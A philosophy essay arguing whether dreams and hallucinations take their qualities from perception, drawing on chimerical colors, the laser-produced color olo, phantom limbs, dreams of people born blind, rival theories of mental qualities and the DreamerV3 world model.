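The model also predicts how these colors fade. A stygian blue produced by staring at yellow and then looking at black should lose its hue but stay dark. One produced by staring at white and then looking at blue should lose its darkness but keep its hue. Reports that match such specific predictions would be harder to attribute to suggestion than a single report of a strange color. However, Churchland relies largely on his own observations and on color plates that let readers try the procedure themselves.

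Churchland and Johnston disagree about supersaturated, or hyperbolic, red. Churchland's model leaves almost no room beyond saturated red, which is already at 95 out of 100, so he predicts that a hyperbolic red will be feeble or fail to appear. Manzotti calls supersaturated red a myth because staring at green produces a magenta afterimage, not a red one. Macpherson replies that one could stare at cyan instead. But she accepts that afterimages don't seem to follow the pairs of opposites in the standard model, and she wants more experiments before anyone treats chimerical colors as established.

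If they are real, a defender of borrowing can explain stygian blue as a new combination of familiar features, since Ana has seen things that dark and things of that hue. Much as people who have seen gold and a mountain can picture a golden mountain, she could combine the two. Supersaturated red is harder to explain because it requires more saturation than she has ever seen. She could extend the line from pink to red, but her discriminations don't establish that the line continues. Supersaturated red has neighbors on only one side, unlike the missing blue, which had a neighbor on each side to fix its place.

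Churchland thinks color qualities are patterns of activity in certain cells, so he can say that the cells' range of activity determines the range of color qualities. Rosenthal's theory also leaves some room for perceptual states to differ in ways that ordinary stimuli never reveal. Berger, in *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism*, quotes him as saying that these states must differ "at least as finely" as the properties they discriminate, which means they could differ more finely. Clark ruled out such extra differences for the sake of parsimony, but chimerical colors would be evidence that they exist.

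Experiences of supersaturated red would also be a problem for Berger's quality-space semantics, because no perceptible color has that position in the quality space, so a state in that position would have no color to represent. Macpherson raises a similar objection to theories on which an experience represents whatever it reliably tracks, since vision cannot have tracked a color that nothing has.

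### Olo

Afterimages fade within seconds, so they are hard to measure. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hold an extreme color steady by aiming light at individual cones.

Any ordinary light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L or S cones, because the cone types respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths. To get around this, Fong and colleagues classified 1,000 to 2,000 cones by type in a small patch of a participant's retina. They tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and fired about 100,000 tiny pulses of laser light per second at selected cones. They named the color that someone would see if only M cones responded "olo". Participants saw it in a square a little under one degree wide, four degrees from where they were looking.

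Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light that cones captured stayed in the target cone, while neighboring cones caught the rest. One participant had about 62 L, 30 M and 8 S cones in every hundred. If 100 units of light are aimed at the M cones in such a retina, each M cone gets about 33/30 + 67/100 ≈ 1.8 units, and each L cone gets 67/100 ≈ 0.7. Each M cone therefore gets nearly three times as much light as each L cone, whereas with perfect aim the L cones would get none.

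This was still enough to take participants past the usual edge. The laser-made color alternated with an adjustable one in the same place, and participants turned dials until the two matched. Five people made 222 matches across the various colors that the system produced. When the adjustable color was light of nearly a single wavelength, which is as saturated as ordinary light gets, all the participants who tried to match olo had to add white to it first. Adding white makes a color less saturated, so the reasoning is simple:

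olo + white = the most saturated ordinary teal, so olo = that teal − white

Olo must be more saturated than single-wavelength teal. Participants always rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for single-wavelength lights of matching hue, which were between 501 and 512 nanometers. They described olo with words such as "teal" and "blue-greenish".

Expectation is a poor explanation of the results, even though three of the five participants were coauthors who knew the purpose of the study. On some trials, Fong and colleagues aimed the pulses two cones away from their targets without telling participants, and the color they saw shifted toward the laser's color. Participants could also tell which way a red line on an olo background was tilted when the pulses were on target, but could only guess when they were off target.

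Churchland's model does less well here. If M is 100 and the other cones are at 0, the green–red value is 0 and the blue–yellow value is 75, which should be a yellowish green, but people saw a bluish green. The mismatch may be only because the model is a simplification, but it shows that we can't yet calculate how an unfamiliar color will look from those equations.

Laser light causes olo, so it is not an internally generated state, although its stimulus doesn't occur in nature. Rosenthal's method therefore applies to it without adjustment. An experimenter could start from an ordinary teal and move outward one JND at a time, adding new places to the map. The map's old edge reflected the samples that were available, and the same may be true of the edge that supersaturated red seems to cross. Someone could try to match a hyperbolic afterimage to a color that Fong and colleagues' method produces.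 A match would give the afterimage a place on the map that perception can fix.

An opponent can reply that this makes the theory admit too many qualities. If Ana's space included olo before anyone had built the machine, it must include every quality that some possible stimulation could enable her to use in discrimination. Electrodes in her visual cortex might add still more. The space would then depend on how she is wired rather than on what she can tell apart, and Rosenthal's theory would be hard to distinguish from Churchland's. Rosenthal could avoid this by requiring the stimulation to reach her through a sense organ. Olo meets that requirement, but other unusual colors may not.

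### Reddish green

A color can look both reddish and bluish, as purple does, but people don't ordinarily see anything as both reddish and greenish. In the usual color space, a straight line from red to green passes through gray, and paths that avoid gray pass through yellow or blue.

In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported a way to produce the missing mixture of red and green. They placed a red stripe next to a green one and used an eye tracker to keep the boundary still on the observer's retina. An image that stays still on the retina fades, and the brain fills in the area from its surroundings, here red on one side and green on the other. Some observers saw tiny red and green dots, and some saw islands of one color in the other. Others reported a color they had never seen before, and some of them, including an artist with a large color vocabulary, couldn't name it.

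Hsieh and Tse asked observers to match the filled-in color instead of describing it, and the observers chose an ordinary brown. But this experiment relied on observers to stare steadily and didn't use an eye tracker. Vincent Billock and colleagues used one and adjusted the red and green to look equally bright to each observer. Six of seven observers then reported new colors, and the seventh saw gray. When the brightnesses differed, observers saw only dots or islands. Macpherson regards this as fairly substantial evidence, but notes that Billock and colleagues didn't test whether an ordinary color would match. Without that test, it is hard to rule out that observers were calling an odd brown "reddish green."

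The philosopher Michael Newall thinks that some painted skies make viewers experience a bluish yellow. The sky seems to fade from blue to yellow without passing through green, yet a strip cut from the middle is gray.

If reddish green exists, quality-space theory needs another dimension to represent it. For example, redness and greenness could have separate scales from 0 to 100. Saturated red would be (100, 0), green (0, 100) and gray (0, 0), while a reddish green might be (50, 50). The usual axis records only the difference between the two numbers, so it would give reddish green the same value as gray. Macpherson similarly proposes adding dimensions so that an unbroken series of shades can run from red to green without passing through gray, yellow or blue.

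Reddish green is harder for the theory to explain than supersaturated red, because Ana's ordinary discriminations never vary redness and greenness independently. A defender could reply that displays with a stabilized boundary are stimuli too. If observers could reliably distinguish slightly redder displays from slightly greener ones, JNDs among the displays would define the new dimension. But the color in the filled-in area isn't the color of anything in the display. The gray banana that looks yellow is an easier case, because other things had already fixed yellow*. Crane and Piantanida suggest that the new colors arise in the cortex, free from the opposition between red and green at earlier stages. If they are right, it seems more accurate to say that the visual system has a quality that perception did not fix.

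The observers also said they couldn't imagine these colors beforehand but could afterward. Their later images would then draw on an experience, but not one of perceiving anything reddish green. Macpherson asks how such an experience could teach people what a color is like if nothing had that color. *Hallucination Without Sensible Qualities* offers one answer, that a hallucination can teach someone what a quality is like without presenting her with it. Rosenthal has a simpler answer, because on his view the observer's own state can have the quality even if no object has the color. He would still need to explain what gave the state that quality.

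Synesthesia raises a similar problem. Synesthetes have extra sensations, such as seeing black numerals as colored. V. S. Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard discuss color-blind synesthetes whose numerals have colors that they never see in the world. They suggest that the numerals activate the color areas of the cortex directly, bypassing the limits of the retina. These colors may have places in other people's quality spaces, but Rosenthal tests one individual at a time, so that doesn't help him. He could reply that the person's cortex would support the extra discriminations if the eyes supplied the right signals, but this again appeals to how the person's brain is wired instead of what the person can do.

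### Limbs that were never there

People who lose an arm often continue to feel it. Borrowing can easily explain this, since the arm used to provide such sensations. But some people born without a limb also feel one. According to *Changes in Sensorimotor Cortical Activation in Children Using Prostheses and Prosthetic Simulators*, mail-in surveys put the proportion at 8 to 18 percent.

In 2000 Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman born without forearms or legs who had vivid phantom sensations of them. *How the Mind Creates the Body and What Can Go Wrong* reports that when she "moved" the missing parts, activity increased in the premotor and parietal cortex but not in the primary sensorimotor areas, which handle touch and movement most directly. So her phantoms don't seem to replay the activity that a real hand would produce.

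*Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* describes magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex in four people who were born without a limb and had no phantom sensations. The stimulation made muscles in the stump contract, but they didn't feel a missing hand move. Brugger's patient did feel her phantom hand move when stimulated this way. However, the movement never felt like the twitch that people who have lost a limb report, and it often came long after the pulse. The paper suggests that her sensations come from a different kind of representation.

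Her case may not require many new qualities. She had upper arms, so she presumably knew what pressure and movement felt like there, and a feeling of pressure in a phantom finger could derive from those sensations. But she could not have learned from her own skin how a touch on the thumb differs in location from one on the little finger. This is not a problem for Clark, who denies that location is a mental quality, but Rosenthal has to explain how her phantom fingers came to have felt locations.

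Longo, Long and Haggard (2012), in *Mapping the Invisible Hand*, describe one view on which phantoms reflect an innate organization of the cortex, and another on which people generalize from seeing other people's bodies. The second view would help Rosenthal somewhat, because vision could provide the layout of a hand. But the layout alone would not provide the feeling of a hand, just as knowing the order of the colors does not provide color qualities.

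On the innate view, perception never fixed where this woman feels her phantom fingers, at least not in her lifetime. A defender could appeal to her ancestors, whose hands did discriminate between touches, but the space would then belong to the species and not to her. The surveys give some reason to doubt that an innate layout is sufficient, since most people born without a limb report no phantom.

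### Dreams of people born blind

Someone who has never seen anything does not discriminate among hues, so she has no color space of her own for her dreams to draw on. If she dreamed in color, her dreams would be a much clearer counterexample than a phantom finger.

Reports conflict on whether people who were born blind or lost their sight early have visual dreams. *Mental Imagery in Dreams of Congenitally Blind People* analyzed 180 dreams that seven people born blind had contributed to an online collection. Sounds, touches, smells and tastes were more common than in the dreams of sighted people, but some dreams also contained visual imagery. A review, *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind*, finds such imagery in several other studies. It also finds exceptions in studies that concluded that neither group has visual dreams. One exception was a man who insisted that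 his dream imagery was not metaphorical, but he had lost his sight at four, so the imagery could have come from what he saw before then.

Some people born blind have drawn their dreams, and according to the review, their drawings were about as accurate as those of sighted people, though somewhat less detailed. This is good evidence that they dream of shapes and spatial layouts, but these need not be visual, because people can learn shapes by touch and locate things by ear. In one study, some blind participants used such rich visual language that the people talking to them began to doubt that they were blind. This doesn't settle whether their dreams are visual either, because blind people can learn a lot about color from conversation, as Marmor's blind students had.

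Brain activity would also be difficult to interpret. Andrade (2021), in *Do congenitally blind people have visual dreams?*, notes that touch and hearing can influence how visual areas develop in people who have never seen. Activity in those areas during a dream might therefore accompany a felt shape or a sound rather than a visual image.

A hue dreamed by someone blind from birth would be the crucial evidence, but nearly every way of identifying one relies on earlier sight. The dreamer has no seen colors to compare with her dream, researchers have no recordings of her seeing red to train a decoder on, and there is no type of state that red things normally cause in her. Only the counterfactual rule might apply. Perhaps her dream has red* because the same state would help her pick out red things if her eyes worked. If surgeons gave her sight and she immediately recognized a color from her dreams,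 that would be some evidence for this, although her memory of the dream could mislead her. Her recognition would also suggest that her visual system had developed the quality before perception could fix it.

Blind people who can tell light from dark differ from those who have never seen any light, because their quality space has at least a dimension of brightness. A bright flash in a dream could therefore get its quality from that space in the ordinary way. Studies of blind people's dreams would be more useful for this question if they separated the two groups.

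## Other accounts of what fixes the quality of a dream or an image

Theories of mental qualities other than quality-space theory may more easily allow for a dream of red in someone blind from birth, but they have their own problems. We can compare them first on a simple case, where Ana hallucinates a ripe tomato on an empty table, and then on a creature that has dreamed all its life without perceiving anything.

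### Representing red when nothing is red

Representationalists hold that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. Dretske, in *Experience as Representation*, compares a hallucination to a radar blip that indicates an aircraft approaching from the east at 35,000 feet when there is no aircraft. Nothing in the radar set has to be at 35,000 feet for the blip to indicate that altitude. Likewise, Ana's experience represents something as red and tomato-shaped, although nothing there has those properties and nothing in her head has to be red.

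This also explains why a surgeon who looked into Ana's brain would not see what she is experiencing. Similarly, someone who can't read Chinese can see the characters in a Chinese book but can't tell what the story is about.

Dretske and Rosenthal both think that Ana's experience represents red, but they disagree about what its quality is. Rosenthal thinks it is red*, a property of her mental state, and Berger and Rosenthal think that such properties represent in a way that no other properties do. Dretske thinks that the quality Ana is aware of is red, the ordinary color of tomatoes. Her state has the property of representing red, but he doubts that this property looks like anything, just as the meaning of the word "dog" doesn't look like a dog. On his view, then, a hallucination of red doesn't involve red* either, and knowing that it represents red is enough to know its quality.

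We still need to know what makes a state of Ana's brain represent red. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske takes all representational facts to be facts about informational functions. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, even when its needle sticks. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating red and still occur when nothing is red. Dretske traces the functions of sensory states to the evolution of the species, and those of beliefs to individual learning. His view is closer to borrowing than it first appears, because a hallucination gets its quality from the function that states of its type have in perception.

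Dretske also says that people who hallucinate are aware of properties that nothing has. Schellenberg (2019) objects in *Perceptual Consciousness as a Mental Activity* that such properties are not located in space or time and don't cause anything, so it is unclear how anyone could be aware of them through the senses. Aydede (2023) argues in *What Constitutes Phenomenal Character?* that the properties an experience represents cannot constitute what the experience is like. Representationalists take Ana's hallucination to be the same kind of experience as seeing a tomato. If so, the redness of an actual tomato can't be what makes seeing it reddish, because her hallucination is reddish without a tomato.

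A representationalist could stop talking about awareness and say only that Ana's state represents red, as a story might. But the sentence "the tomato is red" also represents red, and nobody has a reddish experience just by reading it. Dretske accepts that he needs to distinguish experiences from thoughts, and he says that experiences get their functions from evolution and thoughts get theirs from learning. But it is hard to see why having an evolved function should make something look red.

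Mental images raise a further problem, because if Ana sees a shade and then faintly imagines it, both states represent the same color but differ in intensity. Kent Bach makes a similar objection to Dretske, that things look blurry to people who take off their glasses, yet don't seem to have become blurry. Dretske replies that the experience represents sharp things as having fuzzy edges. This reply doesn't help much with images, because a faint image of a tomato does not represent a faint tomato.

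Ned Block argued that hearing something overhead and seeing something overhead are different experiences of the same property. Michael Tye, who also has a representational theory of consciousness (*Fred Dretske, Naturalizing the Mind*, 1997), answered that hearing also represents loudness. Dretske adds that an experience may represent the channel through which its information arrives. Ana's image could then differ from her perception because only the perception represents its information as coming through her eyes.

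### Making the tomato part of the experience

Naive realists think that when Ana sees a tomato, the tomato is part of her experience. On their view, the redness she is aware of belongs to the tomato, and she is aware of it directly. Even Schellenberg, who rejects this account, thinks it makes perceptual consciousness less mysterious. But when Ana hallucinates a tomato, there is no tomato to be part of her experience.

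M. G. F. Martin, a leading naive realist, therefore gives hallucination a separate account. On his view, "it looks to Ana as if there is a red tomato" means that she is either seeing one or having a hallucination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits J. M. Hinton with showing that such a statement can be true even if seeing and hallucinating share no kind of experience. When a hallucination has the same immediate causes in the brain as seeing, Martin says only that Ana could not tell it from seeing by reflecting on it.

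He has a reason for saying so little. Suppose Ana's brain state were enough to give her hallucination a reddish quality. She would be in the same brain state when she saw a tomato, so it would give her the same quality then, and the tomato would seem to contribute nothing. *Hallucination Without Sensible Qualities* defends the blunter "Null View", that such hallucinations present no object or sensible quality to the mind. Extending this view to dreams could solve the problem of the missing stimulus by denying that dreams have mental qualities, even though they seem to.

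Martin has difficulty explaining why Ana seems to see a tomato and not a lime. He can say that she can't tell her experience from seeing something red, but that leaves open why she can't. Critics also object that he allows differences in consciousness that nobody could ever notice. A naive realist can answer that people sometimes fail to notice differences between their experiences, but it is harder to accept a difference this large that no amount of reflection would reveal.

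Martin's account of imagery is more positive. He thinks that to visualize a tomato is to imagine seeing one, a version of the view that an image represents a perceptual experience. This would explain why images have a point of view. When Ana pictures a tomato to the left of some limes, the tomato is on the left only for someone looking from a certain place. Her image would then depend on perception much as borrowing requires, because it represents an experience that has a red thing as a part, but the image itself would not need to have red*.

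The experiments on binocular rivalry are harder to reconcile with this account, since an imagined grating affected what people saw next much as a faint real one did. Perhaps the brain has to use its visual system to represent an experience of seeing. How naive realists explain dreams depends on whether dreaming is a kind of imagining. If it is, Martin's account of images could cover dreams too. If dreams are hallucinations, he can say little more than that dreamers can't tell them from perception.

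### Red as a place in a neural structure

Neural structuralists agree with quality-space theorists that relations fix mental qualities, but they look for the relations in the brain. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, assumes that an experience gets its specific quality entirely from its place in a structure of qualities, and that the structure of certain neural states mirrors that structure.

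The mirroring is a mapping h from neural states to qualities that preserves relations. Suppose that n₁ and n₂ are slightly different neural states that both map to red*, so that h(n₁) = h(n₂) = red*, and that h(n₃) = orange* and h(n₄) = yellow*. If n₃ lies between n₁ and n₄ in the neural structure, then orange* must lie between red* and yellow* in the quality space, which it does. Lyre allows several neural states to share a quality because brains change over time, but every quality must have at least one neural state that maps to it.

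In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) propose a test for which brain activity underlies an experience. By their test, activity that varies with the colors people see but does not preserve the similarities among those colors does not underlie color experience. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger found that activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex, does preserve these similarities, which makes V4 a good candidate.

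On this view, Ana's hallucination is reddish because her neural state occupies the position that corresponds to red*. The hallucination is inaccurate, but it gets its quality in the same way as an accurate perception. The account also allows for chimerical colors, which Fink and colleagues cite as experiences without a matching external stimulus.

Lyre's structuralism is more holistic than Rosenthal's theory. He expects people with red–green color blindness to experience all colors differently from other people, in addition to confusing red and green. He also thinks that as people lose the ability to hear the highest pitches, pitches they used to hear as merely high come to sound very high. If he is right, a whistle in an old man's dream could sound higher than the same whistle did in his dreams as a boy. Rosenthal defines a quality by its nearest neighbors, so losing distant pitches would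 not by itself change how the whistle sounds.

The view faces a problem that the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. We can arrange any collection of things in any structure if there are enough of them. Three coffee cups can stand in for red*, orange* and yellow* if we declare one cup to be "between" the other two. So the claim that the brain contains a structure like that of the colors is nearly trivial until we specify which neural relations count.

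Lyre answers that relations of space and time can pass from the world into the brain. If something touches Ana near the wrist and then near the elbow, two different nerve fibers become active in the same order. The senses also overlap. Ana can see that a surface is black and feel that the sun has warmed it, and this overlap helps connect the rest of the neural structure to the world. The answer is reasonable for perception, but it reintroduces stimuli into a theory that seemed able to do without them.

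Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that quality depends on the computational context of the neural activity as well as on a structural match. If that context includes what the brain can do with a state, such as using it to sort tomatoes from limes, neural structuralism moves closer to quality-space theory.

### Qualities with a nature of their own

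Many people find it natural to think that the redness of an experience belongs to the experience itself, and that its relations to other colors follow from what it is like. Fink and colleagues attribute this view to the philosophers C. I. Lewis and Joseph Levine. On this view, similarities may help us identify an experience but don't determine its quality. Orange* is between red* and yellow* much as a 5-kilogram stone is between stones of 4 and 6 kilograms. The stone's mass would be the same if the other stones didn't exist.

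Lyre asks how qualities could account for the similarities among colors if they are intrinsic and therefore unrelated. The comparison with mass also helps answer this objection. Masses are usually taken to be intrinsic, but they have an order, so intrinsic qualities could have one too.

*A Theory of Sense Data* (2024) defends a version of this view on which people are acquainted with inner items called sense-data in both perception and hallucination. Sense-data exist in a private mental space and have all the properties they appear to have. Unlike older theories, this one treats them as first-person presentations of neural states. On this account, Ana's hallucination seems to present a quality because a sense-datum really has that quality.

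The difficulty is that we have no independent way to check which quality a sense-datum has. If someone's red and green experiences could be swapped while all relations and responses stayed the same, no experiment could detect the swap. Lyre admits he can't rule out such a swap as a bare metaphysical possibility, but he thinks calling qualities primitive only restates the problem of consciousness.

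Rosenthal tries to explain why the intrinsic view is appealing. Since Galileo, people have thought physics must describe the world mathematically, and colors as they appear to us don't seem to fit such a description. So philosophers located colors in the mind and continued to think of them in terms of how they appear. Rosenthal replies that we don't ordinarily think of colors this way, because we believe a tomato stays red when nobody is looking at it. This plausibly explains how people came to hold the intrinsic view, but someone could hold it for other reasons, such as simply being convinced that there is more to the redness of an experience than its relations.

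### A creature that has only dreamed

Suppose Milo has been asleep since before he was born. He has never seen, heard or touched anything, but he dreams, and some of his dreams seem to contain red things. Whether those dreams really have red* depends on what else we say about him. In one version, he has working senses that he has never used. In another, he has no senses. In a third, he is an exact duplicate of Ana who came into existence by chance while she was asleep. The table gives the answers that each account seems to imply.

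| What fixes the quality | Working but unused senses | No senses | Chance duplicate of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to discriminate | Red* | No red* | Red* |
| The dreamer's own past perception | No red* | No red* | No red* |
| Evolved function (Dretske) | Represents red | Doesn't represent red, unless his ancestors had senses | Doesn't represent red |
| The perceived object (Martin) | At most, he can't tell it from seeing red | The same | The same |
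| Neural structure (Lyre) | Red*, if he has the structure | Red*, if he has the structure | Red* |
| Intrinsic nature | Could be reddish | Could be reddish | Reddish, if qualities depend only on the brain |

The version with unused senses best separates present capacity from past use. We have to stipulate that Milo's visual system developed normally without input. This may be unrealistic, since cells in the computer models of neural maps that Lyre describes organize themselves by adjusting to their inputs. But if Milo could tell tomatoes from limes as soon as he woke up, he has the capacity and has never used it.

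If the capacity to perceive is what matters, Milo can dream in red* without ever having seen red, just as Hume's man could imagine the missing shade of blue without having seen it. Milo hasn't strictly borrowed red* from perception, because he has never perceived anything. To keep the word "borrowing", we should say that the capacity to perceive fixes the space, whether or not the dreamer has used that capacity.

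Schellenberg reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. She thinks that seeing a white cup involves using capacities whose function is to single out things like white surfaces and cup shapes. Someone who hallucinates a white cup uses the same capacities but fails to single anything out, much as a person can use the concept of a horse while pointing at an empty field. She doesn't require that the person has already used these capacities successfully, because they might be innate or acquired through testimony or imagination. She leaves open whether someone, somewhere, must have perceived the relevant kind of thing.

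Past use may still matter for some qualities. Rosenthal thinks that each sense has its own qualities of size and shape, and that people learn very early in life to match them across the senses. Milo has never had the chance to learn this, so a ball in his dream might look round and feel round without seeming to him to have a single shape.

The man with Charles Bonnet syndrome who saw red and blue cartoons is the opposite case to Milo. If he really could no longer tell red from blue, he had lost a capacity he once used. A theory that requires a present capacity excludes his hallucinations, and one that requires past use excludes Milo's dreams. To include both, a quality-space theorist could require that a person has the capacity now or had it in the past. This requirement follows from the same-type rule, because a state's type doesn't depend on whether the person's eyes have failed or haven't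 opened yet.

The answer changes if Milo has no senses at all. We could ask what he would discriminate if surgeons gave him eyes, but that would depend on how they connected them. With different connections, the same brain state could respond to red things, green things, or the sound of a trumpet. If nothing about Milo makes one set of connections the right one, nothing makes his state red* rather than green*. But if his brain has a pathway suited to signals from eyes, he is more like a person whose eyes are missing, and the question is more likely to have an answer.

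Schellenberg thinks a brain in a vat could hallucinate white cups. This is easiest to accept if the brain has innate capacities whose function is to single out such things, and harder if it has no connection to any creature that perceives. Lyre's view is also less clear here than the table suggests. He holds that qualities cannot differ without a neural difference, so the right neural structure should be enough for them. But he also says that a neural map represents something only if the two have a suitable causal connection. A map in someone's brain that happened to match a crater on the moon would not represent the crater if the person had never been there. If qualities depend on what neural maps represent, Milo has none. Lyre treats representational content as little more than a useful way to describe neural states, so he would probably say Milo's dreams have qualities. But he would then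 need to solve Newman's problem without relying on perception.

Naive realists face a different problem in all three versions. Milo has nothing to compare with his dream, so Martin would have to mean that it is indistinguishable from a perception Milo might have had. And if Milo can't reflect on his experiences at all, he can't tell his dream from seeing green by reflecting on it, any more than he can tell it from seeing red.

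The chance duplicate has working eyes that it has never used, so for quality-space theory it is much like the first version of Milo. It matters more for Dretske, because a Milo with unused senses could have inherited visual states with the function of indicating red, but a duplicate formed by accident has no ancestors. Philosophers call such a duplicate Swampman, after Donald Davidson's example, and *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes how critics use it against theories that base content on evolution and learning. On Dretske's view, if the duplicate's states have no functions, they represent nothing, so its dream has no reddish quality even though its brain is exactly like Ana's.

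Dretske accepts that two biologically identical organisms could have different experiences, though he admits that few philosophers will agree. He points out that two physically indistinguishable pieces of paper can be photographs of different people, such as twins. But the two photographs look the same, so the comparison makes it easy to believe that Ana and her duplicate dream *of* different things but does much less to show that their dreams differ in what they are like.

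### What borrowing explains

Quality-space theory is not meant to explain why Ana dreams of a tomato on a particular night. A theory of sleep or memory could explain the timing.

A more serious complaint is that borrowing doesn't explain why her dream is reddish rather than greenish either. If we say only that the dream occupies the place for red*, we have just classified it, and we could classify it the same way if sense-data or informational functions gave it its quality.

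The quality-space theorist can reply that giving the dream this place amounts to claiming that it is the sort of state that enables Ana to pick out red things when she is awake. If so, the dream should have some of the same effects as seeing red, such as making her more likely to see red in a later rivalry display. And people who have never been able to distinguish red from green should not have dreams that differ in that way. A filing system would not lead us to expect either result. Some color-blind synesthetes report seeing unfamiliar colors in numerals, which may count against the second prediction.

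An opponent can grant all this and still say that the shared brain state explains the quality, while perception merely helps us identify it. The quality-space theorist can't just reply that we have no other way to identify the quality, because a good guide to a quality may not be what makes it that quality. The better reply is that a brain state has thousands of features, and its role in discrimination determines which of them matter to its quality. Similarly, the wood and shape of a chess piece explain its weight and why it fits in its box, but it is a knight because of how it moves in the game.

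I think this reply answers the charge that borrowing only classifies, as long as researchers can find the shared state. It would then explain why Ana's dream has one quality rather than another, though not why having that quality is like anything for her, which Rosenthal leaves to a theory of consciousness. It won't persuade someone who thinks redness has a nature of its own, since that person will deny that red* is anything like being a knight.

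The Milo with no senses would be the best test for deciding between these accounts, but he could not tell us the result. Even if he could speak, he would never have learned which of his dreamed colors other people call "red".

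## Machines that perceive and then simulate: world models and visual reasoning models

Some artificial systems take in images and then go on producing image-like states without them. Researchers can record each of those states, replace it with another and run the system again, whereas nobody can raise a Milo to find out whether he dreams in red. Because Rosenthal allows for unconscious mental qualities, we can ask whether the states have places in a space that perception fixed before we ask whether any of them is conscious.

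### How DreamerV3 sees and simulates

A world model is a network that predicts how its latent states, the internal codes between its input and output, will change. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues built one into DreamerV3, a system that learns to play games and control simulated robots (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025).

Suppose DreamerV3 controlled a robot in Ana's kitchen, with a camera that sometimes cuts out. At each moment it would do the following.

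1. The model updates its memory, h, from its previous memory, its previous latent state and the robot's last action.
2. If a camera image x arrives, the encoder uses h and x to assign probabilities to the possible latent states z. We write these probabilities as q(z|h, x).
3. If no image arrives, a predictor assigns the probabilities from memory alone. We write these as p(z|h).
4. The model draws a latent state from q or p. A decoder can turn that state and h into a picture.

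Each latent state is made up of many codes, each chosen separately from a list. The encoder and the predictor use the same lists, but the predictor could still use the encoder's code for green to represent red. Borrowing therefore also requires training that makes the two use each code for the same thing.

During training there is an image for every moment, so the model can compute both q and p and compare them using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up q × ln(q/p) over the possible codes. The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same, and it grows as p gives less probability to the codes that q favors. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Here is an invented example with one choice among three codes, while the tomato is in view.

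| Code | Encoder's probability q | Predictor's probability p | q × ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.230 |
| Orange | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |

The divergence KL(q‖p) is about 0.09 nats. It enters the training loss twice:

- Dynamics loss: max(1, KL(q‖p)), with q held fixed
- Representation loss: 0.1 × max(1, KL(q‖p)), with p held fixed

The dynamics loss trains the predictor to match the encoder's output, and the representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce codes closer to the predictor's output. Another term trains the model to reconstruct the image from h and z. Without a term like this, the encoder could make prediction trivial by producing the same code for every image.

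The floor of 1 nat guards against the same danger. In the example, max(1, 0.09) is 1, and it stays at 1 if p changes slightly, so a divergence this small produces no pull. But the divergences of separate choices add up. Ten choices like this one would total 0.92 nats, still under the floor, while twelve would total 1.10 nats, enough to produce a pull again.

The floor also allows a large mismatch in a single feature. Suppose the encoder gives nearly all its probability to the red code, and the predictor's output matches the encoder's on everything except color. The divergence is then −ln p, where p is the probability that the predictor gives to red. It reaches 1 nat when p is 0.37, so these two losses would not correct a predictor that gave red little more than a one-in-three chance.

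### Why this resembles borrowing

When the camera cuts out, DreamerV3 produces the kind of state that an image would probably have caused. This is close to what the same-type rule requires of Ana's dream. The predicted state also tends to be less certain than the encoded one, as p is in the table, because the predictor has less information. We could compare p to an image that occupies a region of the quality space, except that the model then draws one definite code from p. Each simulation would contain a tomato of a particular color, but the color could vary between simulations.

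The best evidence that predicted states can stand in for encoded ones comes from how DreamerV3 learns to act. Its actor, the network that chooses actions, learns only from simulations of about 15 steps that start from states the encoder produced. When the agent plays the real game, the actor receives states from the encoder instead. If the two kinds of state used unrelated codes, the actor's training would be useless. Yet all ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained on the video game Minecraft found a diamond at some point, which requires a long series of steps such as making tools.

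This success doesn't show that every feature carries over. If no reward depends on the color of a tomato, the predictor could get the color wrong without making the actor perform any worse. A test of borrowed color would need tasks in which reward depends on color.

DreamerV3's representation loss adjusts the encoder to suit the predictor, so the model also differs from the usual picture of borrowing, in which perception fixes the code before simulation uses it. Ana's case would be similar if her color space had shifted slightly to make her dreams easier to produce. The predictor's influence on the encoder seems modest, because the representation loss has a low weight. Hafner and colleagues also found that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs, and much less on learning to predict rewards, so the agent's observations are the main influence on the code.

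The encoder uses memory as well as the image, so the same tomato could produce different latent states depending on earlier inputs. To find a single state that red things cause, we would have to look for something that stays the same across many input histories, much as we would look for N-red in Ana's brain across changes in lighting.

### How simulations drift

Hafner and colleagues gave the model five frames from a maze and the full list of upcoming actions, then had it predict the next 45 frames without seeing any of them. Each predicted state becomes part of the memory the model uses to predict the next one, so a mistake can persist.

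Suppose the simulated tomato has a 2 percent chance of changing color at each step and never changes back. The chance that it is still the right color is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74 percent, after 15 steps and 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40 percent, after 45. Errors in a real model may grow faster, because the model mostly learns to predict from memories that recent images have kept accurate. One mistake can leave it with a memory unlike any in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. A new camera image would let the encoder correct the memory, but a long simulation has no new images.

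Drift of this kind makes a simulation inaccurate, but its states can still have a place in the perceptual code. If the tomato turns green after thirty steps, the model may be in the sort of state that green things cause. Ana's dreams don't have to match her kitchen either. Drift is a problem for borrowing only when it leads to states that no image would produce, because perception hasn't given those states a place in the code.

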